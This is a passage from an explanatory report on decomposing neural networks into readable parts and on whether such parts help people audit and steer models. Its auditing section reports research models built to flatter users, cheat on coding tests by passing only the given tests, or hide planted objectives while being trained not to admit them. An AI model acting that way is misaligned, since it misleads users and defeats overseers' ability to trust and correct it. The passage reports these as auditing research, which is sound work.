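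The low scores could mean that VPD has not yet found the right pieces or, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, that a network has many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. An auditor could accept having many decompositions if each one predicted the results of interventions. It would be a bigger problem for maintenance, because a second run on the same model might not contain a close match for the emoticon piece. Notes about what each piece does would then apply only to the run that produced those pieces. After every update from the supplier, the company's engineers would have to decompose the new model and work out again what its pieces do.

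## Replacing parts of a network with readable programs

A component that VPD finds in a weight table is a column and a row of numbers, so somebody still has to work out what it does. Other researchers translate part of a network into Python code or an equation, replace the original with the translation, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. If this worked for the company's assistant, an auditor could read how it decides that an order needs a second approval, and an engineer could change the line responsible.

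### From a small network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, translated whole networks, though very small ones. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks. These are an older design that reads a list one item at a time and carries forward a "hidden state", a vector that holds whatever the network needs to remember. One of their networks added two binary numbers, reading a pair of digits at each step. MIPS has four steps:

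1. Train the network. A program looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify it. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so the program changes the axes of the hidden state to make its dimensions interact as little as possible. It then rounds any weight that lies within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Find the discrete states. For the adding network, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which stand for two binary digits: the one to write and the one to carry. In other networks the states form a grid and stand for whole numbers. If they are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the program subtracts 0.2, divides by 1.5 and reads them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.
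4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the network's steps from state to state, and write them as Python.

With clearer names, the program for binary addition amounts to this:

```
carry = 0
for s, t in digit_pairs:      # ones column first
    total = s + t + carry
    write(total % 2)
    carry = 1 if total > 1 else 0
```

The program extracted from the network performs the column addition that children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues used verification software to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing could establish for the network.

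The researchers tested MIPS only on the 62 tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from a few examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The result is early and the tasks were simple, such as adding the last two numbers in a list. Language models have since become far better programmers. The failures are more relevant to language models. Some hidden states were so noisy that the extracted table contained a few wrong entries, and no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most common digit, the network had stored a continuously varying quantity instead of discrete states, and a language model's activations may do the same.

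### Programs in place of attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, translated language models into programs one attention head at a time. The programs replace only the step that sets how much information a head takes from each token. Each program receives the text and returns a table of these proportions, while the head's own weights still determine what information moves.

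The researchers ran four models on short children's stories and recorded the attention of every head. A language model read a summary of each head's strongest links and wrote a Python function to predict them. It then revised the function once, based on where the predictions had been best and worst. The researchers kept whichever version scored better on held-out stories. Writing all 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150.

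The score compares the real proportions $A$ with the predicted ones $\hat A$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum \min(A,\hat A)}{\sum \max(A,\hat A)}$$

Suppose a head divides its attention among three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all of it on the first. The smaller of the two weights for each token add up to 0.7, and the larger add up to 1.3. The score is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or 54%, although the program placed 70% of the attention correctly.

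The best program for each head scored 69% on average for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). The programs fitted BERT, an older model that uses context from both directions, much less well.

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. A few simple patterns therefore fit many heads, and the most common is attending to the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink, and a head that behaves this way may contribute very little.

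Hayes and colleagues tested the programs inside the models by measuring perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. In the most favourable result they report, replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity by 16% on average. That increase would raise a perplexity of 10 to 11.6 and lower the typical probability of the correct token from 10% to 8.6%. The test used the same kind of stories that were used to develop the programs.

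The 16% increase should be compared with what happens without these programs. Using programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads were replaced, so the choice of program clearly matters. Switching heads off was also worse than replacing them in GPT-2 and Llama, but in TinyLlama there was no visible difference between the two methods for roughly the first quarter of heads.

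On six multiple-choice tests, the models did about as well as before with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced. But GPT-2 did nearly as well when the researchers deleted the same heads instead, up to about half of them, and TinyLlama did up to about a third. This casts doubt on Hayes and colleagues' conclusion that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do. "Look at the first token" may be an accurate translation of a head that does almost nothing, but an auditor learns little from it about how the model works.

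### An equation for a list

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the vectors that a network uses to record its input. If a network stored a delivery route to Ghent and then Bruges by adding one vector for each city, the reverse route would have the same vector. A separate vector for each word in each position would avoid this, but 10,000 words in 20 positions would need 200,000 vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls the number required for ordinary language hopelessly large.

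McCoy and colleagues tested a solution from cognitive science, the tensor product representation. It has a vector $f$ for each item and a vector $r$ for each position, or role, and combines them as

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's own axes. In a toy version that leaves them out, let Ghent be (2, 1), Bruges (1, 3), "first" (1, 1) and "second" (1, −1). The route is then

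$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Ghent, first}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Bruges, second}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The reverse route gives different numbers. Multiplying each row by (1, 1), adding the products and halving the sum gives the first stop. The results are (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which represent Ghent.

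To change the second stop to Leuven, with the vector (0, 2), an engineer subtracts the table for "Bruges, second" and adds the one for "Leuven, second":

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

All four numbers change, but the first stop still reads as Ghent. So a structure can be exact and editable even when no single number corresponds to any part of it.

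To look for this structure in a real network, a program adjusts the vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the equation's output is as close as possible to the network's activations. The researchers then replace the activations with the equation's output and let the rest of the network produce an answer. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) had applied the method to recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues began with small networks of several designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the roles counted positions from both ends of the list, every design got at least 97% of its lists completely right on average after the replacement. The equation can't fit every network with any choice of roles, since roles that counted only from the left worked badly for a recurrent network that reversed lists.

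The largest test used GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters and public weights. The test covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences. The researchers replaced the activations for the varying part of each problem at every layer, which took over 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

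They also made 31 kinds of targeted change, and the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 in "−2 + 3 × −4" to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Changes of this kind worked 97.8% of the time, and moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98.0% of the time. To move a word, the researchers had to edit the activations of many tokens, because later tokens also hold information about earlier ones. Editing only the moved word's own activations worked much less well.

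These interventions are unusually precise, but they change activations, so each affects a single run. The equation also relies on a parser that the researchers wrote for each task to identify which word is the subject or which list belongs to the variable `x`. The result therefore doesn't explain how GPT-OSS works out those roles, or how it multiplies 3 by −4 once it has recorded them. McCoy and colleagues leave both questions to later work.

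McCoy and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct whole sentences from a language model's activations at the full stop. For complex sentences and the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the model's own activations and 96% from the equation's. They argue that the model follows a symbolic structure approximately, while the equation follows it exactly. If so, the equation leaves out some of the model's imprecision, and an auditor who studied only the equation could miss the resulting mistakes.

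### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI that leave much less to translate into readable programs. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight table and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it difficult to spread one concept over many neurons.

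The models were trained on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. It must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active at either kind of mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the network writes.

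Gao and colleagues' best evidence that they understand a circuit comes from one that counts brackets in nested lists. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This test used the description of the circuit to find a previously unknown error, which a test on familiar inputs does not do.

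A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the leading ones, and they found it hard to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) has since used models with about 416 million parameters, but with at most 90% of the weights at zero. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe single weights. For each weight, a language model wrote a short Python function specifying when it matters, such as at the words `import` and `from`. They then switched the weight off everywhere except in the places the function specified. A description passed if this restored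 at least 75% of the lost performance and keeping the weight only in the other places restored at most 25%.

On new text, descriptions were reliable for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. The descriptions are also functions that indicate only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so they could not replace the weight.

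### What a successful replacement proves

Replacement is a stronger test than reading a description, because a wrong program can cause visible errors. But it shows only that the program is good enough on the tested inputs. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from a payroll script. A program that imitates a head perfectly everywhere else and fails completely on those tokens would lose about 0.001% of its average score. To catch this failure, the company would need to test the program on payroll scripts specifically, and an auditor looking for an unknown skill wouldn't know which texts to choose.

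A program can also give the right answers through different steps from the network's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoders, which imitate a network's feed-forward blocks, turned a chain of several steps into a sum of shortcuts. If the company's assistant first recalls that the main warehouse is in Ghent and then that Ghent is in Belgium, a replacement could go straight from "main warehouse" to "Belgium". Its answers would match the assistant's until the warehouse moved to Lille. An engineer who then corrected the city would expect the country to change to France, but the replacement would still give Belgium.

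The attention programs calculate a head's attention from the text alone, whereas the real head uses activations from earlier layers. If an engineer changes something in those layers, the real head's attention may change, but the program will still give the same output for the same text.

A circuit can also be enough to produce an answer without being the only part of the model that can produce it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) kept the 20 most important neurons for each of 16 prompts, and on average these gave the expected word about the same probability as the full model did. When these neurons were removed instead, the word kept more than a fifth of its original probability in five cases, which suggests that other parts of the model could also produce it. Deleting such a circuit to remove a skill might therefore leave much of the skill intact.

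When Gao and colleagues removed their circuits, performance on the tasks fell sharply. But Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced their main results and found evidence that the circuits do not match the models' real computations. This may be partly because freezing everything outside a circuit at its average creates conditions that never occur in normal use. Gao and colleagues accept that testing circuits this way is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter test.

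### Errors across many replacements

A translation of one part may be accurate enough by itself but too inaccurate to combine with others. If each replacement raised perplexity by only 1% and the effects multiplied, 48 of them would raise it by 61%. The real total could be smaller if errors cancel, or larger if later parts perform poorly on inputs they have never received.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measured the combined effect of replacing many weight tables. To avoid training a sparse model, they took an ordinary one and approximated each weight table as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. Replacing a single table worked well, even in a model with 27 billion parameters. When they replaced all 48 tables in the small version of GPT-2, the errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90, a perplexity of about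 49.

Further training of the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44, or a perplexity of about 31. This matched a sparse model trained from scratch, while using less than 1% as much text. However, after the extra training the weights no longer approximate GPT-2 table by table, and the repaired model may have learned to do some things differently. A company could audit the repaired model directly if it deployed that model, but if it kept using the original, the audit would describe a different model from the one in use.

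They also trained a sparse model from scratch. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits that supposedly performed them had almost no effect on the score or slightly improved it. Only about 68% of the model's weights were zero, so this does not refute the results from Gao and colleagues' much sparser models.

### Reading a very large program

Even a perfect translation of a large model might be too long to read. If a sparse model had 10 million nonzero weights and each needed a two-line function, about as short as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions get, the translation would be 20 million lines long. The reader would still have to work out how the functions combine. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which were among their simplest, and each took roughly a day of a researcher's time. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum summary (2025),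 pointed out that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals would presumably involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels.

Extracted programs can be hard to understand for reasons other than length. Michaud and colleagues extracted one program that adds the last five numbers in a list. It has five variables that feed into one another, with constants such as 198, 483 and −187. A simplified version just stores recent numbers and adds them. Both are valid Python, but a person can understand the simplified version in seconds and would struggle to say what the other is for. Code extracted from a network has no programmer's names or comments, and nobody has divided it into modules of the kind Parnas recommended. A reader can understand each line and still find the whole hard to follow, as with the deeply nested conditions in Claude Code.

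A large program would still have some advantages over weights. An auditor could search it for every place that uses an order's amount, and use standard programming tools to find unreachable code or trace where a value comes from. For some parts, software could prove that a property always holds, as it did for binary addition. That proof was possible because everyone agrees on what adding two numbers means. The company can also state its approval rule exactly, in one line, but nobody can write an equally exact specification for a helpful answer to a staff question.

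An auditor may need only part of the program. Gao and colleagues propose translating just what a model does in a narrow but important area, such as deception or refusing requests. They would train a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and carried the change across a bridge. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers.

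## Whether people audit and steer decomposed models better

Even if researchers translate part of a network into a short, accurate program, an auditor who reads it may do no better than one who only questions the model. To find out whether readable parts help, researchers have to give them to some auditors and not to others, and compare the results.

### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a very simple model, a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and the fixed numbers were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any differences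 between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature version did. Following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

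This harm depended on the procedure. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and a visible formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the mistake. The formula did harm again in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, except when a message warned them about the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

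These participants were members of the public using a model's advice, which is closer to a clerk's job than an auditor's. The researchers used the formula as an auditor would. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and chose apartments that would expose the problem, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. A readable model may therefore help someone looking for its faults but do little for someone relying on it case by case.

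### Correcting named concepts

People can also correct the concepts in a concept bottleneck. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues reported that such corrections made predictions more accurate, but the corrections came from an "oracle", a program that looked up each concept's true value.

Some newer tests with "human intervention" in their titles don't show what people can do either. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds the top-ranked concept for the correct class to the model's description of a picture. This raised accuracy on a set of difficult flower pictures from 60.6% to 72.8%, but a person would have to know the flower already to choose that concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports the errors that intervention introduces. Changing concepts across a large set of photographs corrected 41% of the model's errors but made 2.7% of its correct answers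 wrong. On bird pictures, the figures were 61% and 9.9%.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease each diagnosed ten images with help from a concept bottleneck model that was right on 70% of them. They could move a slider for each of 22 concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale", and see how the suggested diagnosis changed.

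Seven of the twelve used the sliders, making 93 changes, of which 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The slider users were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The slider users agreed less often with the model's first suggestion. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-judged trust, since the others agreed with the suggestion more often than it was right. However, agreeing less often helps only if people disagree when the model is wrong, and the slider users' accuracy gives little sign that they did.

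In a larger study, 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Seeing the model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's hand, improved their play compared with seeing only the suggestion (p = 0.042). Being able to change the concepts with sliders did not improve it significantly further. Of the 52 people who had sliders, 23 used them. Because people chose whether to use the sliders, comparing those who did with those who didn't may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

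In most groups the corrections made the concepts more accurate but usually did not improve the model's final suggestions. The main exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made worse at reading cards. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the people weighted the concepts differently. A clerk who corrects "two approvals" could likewise fail to improve the network's decision if that decision depends mostly on something else.

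Corrections can work better when the user knows the right value. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier document recommender whose users improved its accuracy by 20% to 47% by editing its concepts. People know what they want to read, but a doctor may be as unsure about a concept as about the diagnosis.

### Searching for planted behaviours

To test auditors of language models, researchers train a model to behave badly in a specific way, teach it not to admit this, and see who can discover the behaviour. In a 2025 contest run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. That count doesn't show how much each team's tools contributed. Human contests are also hard to repeat, because the participants then know the answer.

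In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model against confessing, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

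| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Model completes an answer begun for it | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not examine the model's internals. Each uses a second language model to write many varied inputs. Without this, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

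Five tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit. But they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confessing.

Internal tools helped the agent with some models but not others. One model was sceptical about AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone, and in eight when it could also see features from a sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation and criticism of government gave it ideas for questions. With a tool that supplied varied beginnings for the model's answers, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding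 and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool provides useful evidence but the agent does not reach the right answer.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects which tools seem to work. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks. One of their tools, the logit lens, applies the output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which words they favour. It revealed the quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool can therefore fail because the planting damaged the model. Some planting methods instead leave obvious traces in the activations, which makes a tool look better than it would on a model nobody had tampered with.

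### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and tested its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, apparently because the input names "max" and "min" misled it. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

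The researchers then showed another AI model an original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models studied, and this held for predictors from three companies.

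The tools' outputs usually included both the thing edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions included an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor with access to the model could also run the edited prompt instead of using the tools. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations, so their result applies to reading a model's internals, not to experimenting on them.

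None of these models was built in parts, so the audits are only indirect evidence about modular designs. The tools had to find parts in an undivided network and may have described them poorly. A rule program can record that version 13 of the approval rule blocked an order because the order had only one approver. The activation tools seldom gave causal statements of this kind. A list of active concepts from a model such as Steerling-8B is more like the output of a sparse autoencoder, and auditors might have the same trouble using it.

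### Steering compared with a prompt

If an engineer wants to change a model's behaviour, the simplest method is to ask for the change in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting with fine-tuning and with changing activations on 500 concepts, using two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), how relevant it was to the request ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

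$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the request scores zero. For methods with adjustable strength, the researchers chose the best strength for each concept on half of the requests and measured the score on the other half.

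| Method | Average | Larger model, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for steering | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.191 |

The ranking was different for detecting concepts in text, where the difference between average activations did slightly better than asking a language model. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be poor for controlling it.

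Later work showed that part of the autoencoders' low score came from using the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named features by matching them with the tags people had put on forum posts. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA result but still scored below prompting. The study also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each set, while an engineer with a particular request may need a concept that the autoencoder represents poorly.

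Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider prompting hard to match because developers train models to follow instructions. Their point is fair when the comparison is used to learn about a network's internals, but a company that wants to change a model's behaviour has no reason to use a weaker prompt. They also found that the judging model had scored some answers 0 for a concept even though the text was about that concept or a closely related one. A small trial with students found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method.

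### Counting the unwanted changes

AxBench examines only the steered answers, so it would not reveal that steering a model towards one subject had also made it worse at arithmetic. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. For each test, the side effect is

$$\Delta M = M_{\text{unsteered}} - M_{\text{steered}}$$

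with all scores arranged so that higher is better. If a model's score in mathematics drops from 60% to 55%, the side effect is 5 points. The researchers put 11 such differences on a common scale and averaged them.

A comparison of 23 methods on the same two Gemma models found that some newer ways of changing activations now beat prompting on AxBench's own score, but none had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. In one test on the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance to the request by 0.11. The strongest activation method, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48.

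The side effects are also uneven. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that changing how readily a model refuses requests affected many other safety behaviours, while reasoning scores moved by less than 2% whatever the researchers steered. An engineer who checked only reasoning would have concluded that the change affected nothing but refusals. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a more systematic check, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and columns for 67 behaviours that might change. A company could make a similar table with its change requests as rows and the assistant's other duties as columns.

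These tests also used undivided models. Prompts also steered a late training version of Steerling-8B better than its built-in concept directions did, but that is only one design. AxBench measures only whether a method can add a concept, so its results don't apply to removing the payroll skill.

### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether decomposition helps, a company or laboratory could run the following experiment:

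1. Train a modular and an undivided model on the same data, and continue until they do equally well on tests of general ability. Record any extra computation that the modular one needs.
2. Assign auditors at random to one model or the other, with the same training, time and computing budget. Both groups can use prompts, fine-tuning and the best available tools for their model.
3. Give everyone the same work. They carry out the company's three change requests and look for several faults, some planted and some natural.
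4. Ask the auditors to predict the effects of each intervention, then check the change itself, its off-target effects and whether the removed skill can be recovered.
5. Repeat the work over many updates, including a replacement of the underlying model, and record the hours spent as well as the results.

A third group should get the modular model with the names of its parts hidden or shuffled. If the modular model beats the undivided one but shuffled names work as well as the real ones, the benefit comes from the division and not from people's ability to read it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly changed only how they presented their formula.

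Suppose half of the auditors succeed with the undivided model and 70% with the modular one. If each auditor handles one request, the experiment would need about 90 people per group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person several requests would reduce that number.

None of the studies described here compares how well people audit and steer decomposed and undivided language models. Furby and colleagues come closest in human involvement, because people corrected a model built around named concepts, but the model classified images and each correction applied only to a single case. Basu and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with an ordinary language model, but the two differed in ability and a program made the corrections. Sheshadri and colleagues gave every audit the same budget and tasks, but none of their models was decomposed.

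Researchers could extend the method in *AuditBench* to modular models at much lower cost than a study with people, since an AI agent can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. The results would apply to people only if the agent used its tools about as well as people do, but the *AuditBench* agent did not try the plain version of the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it.
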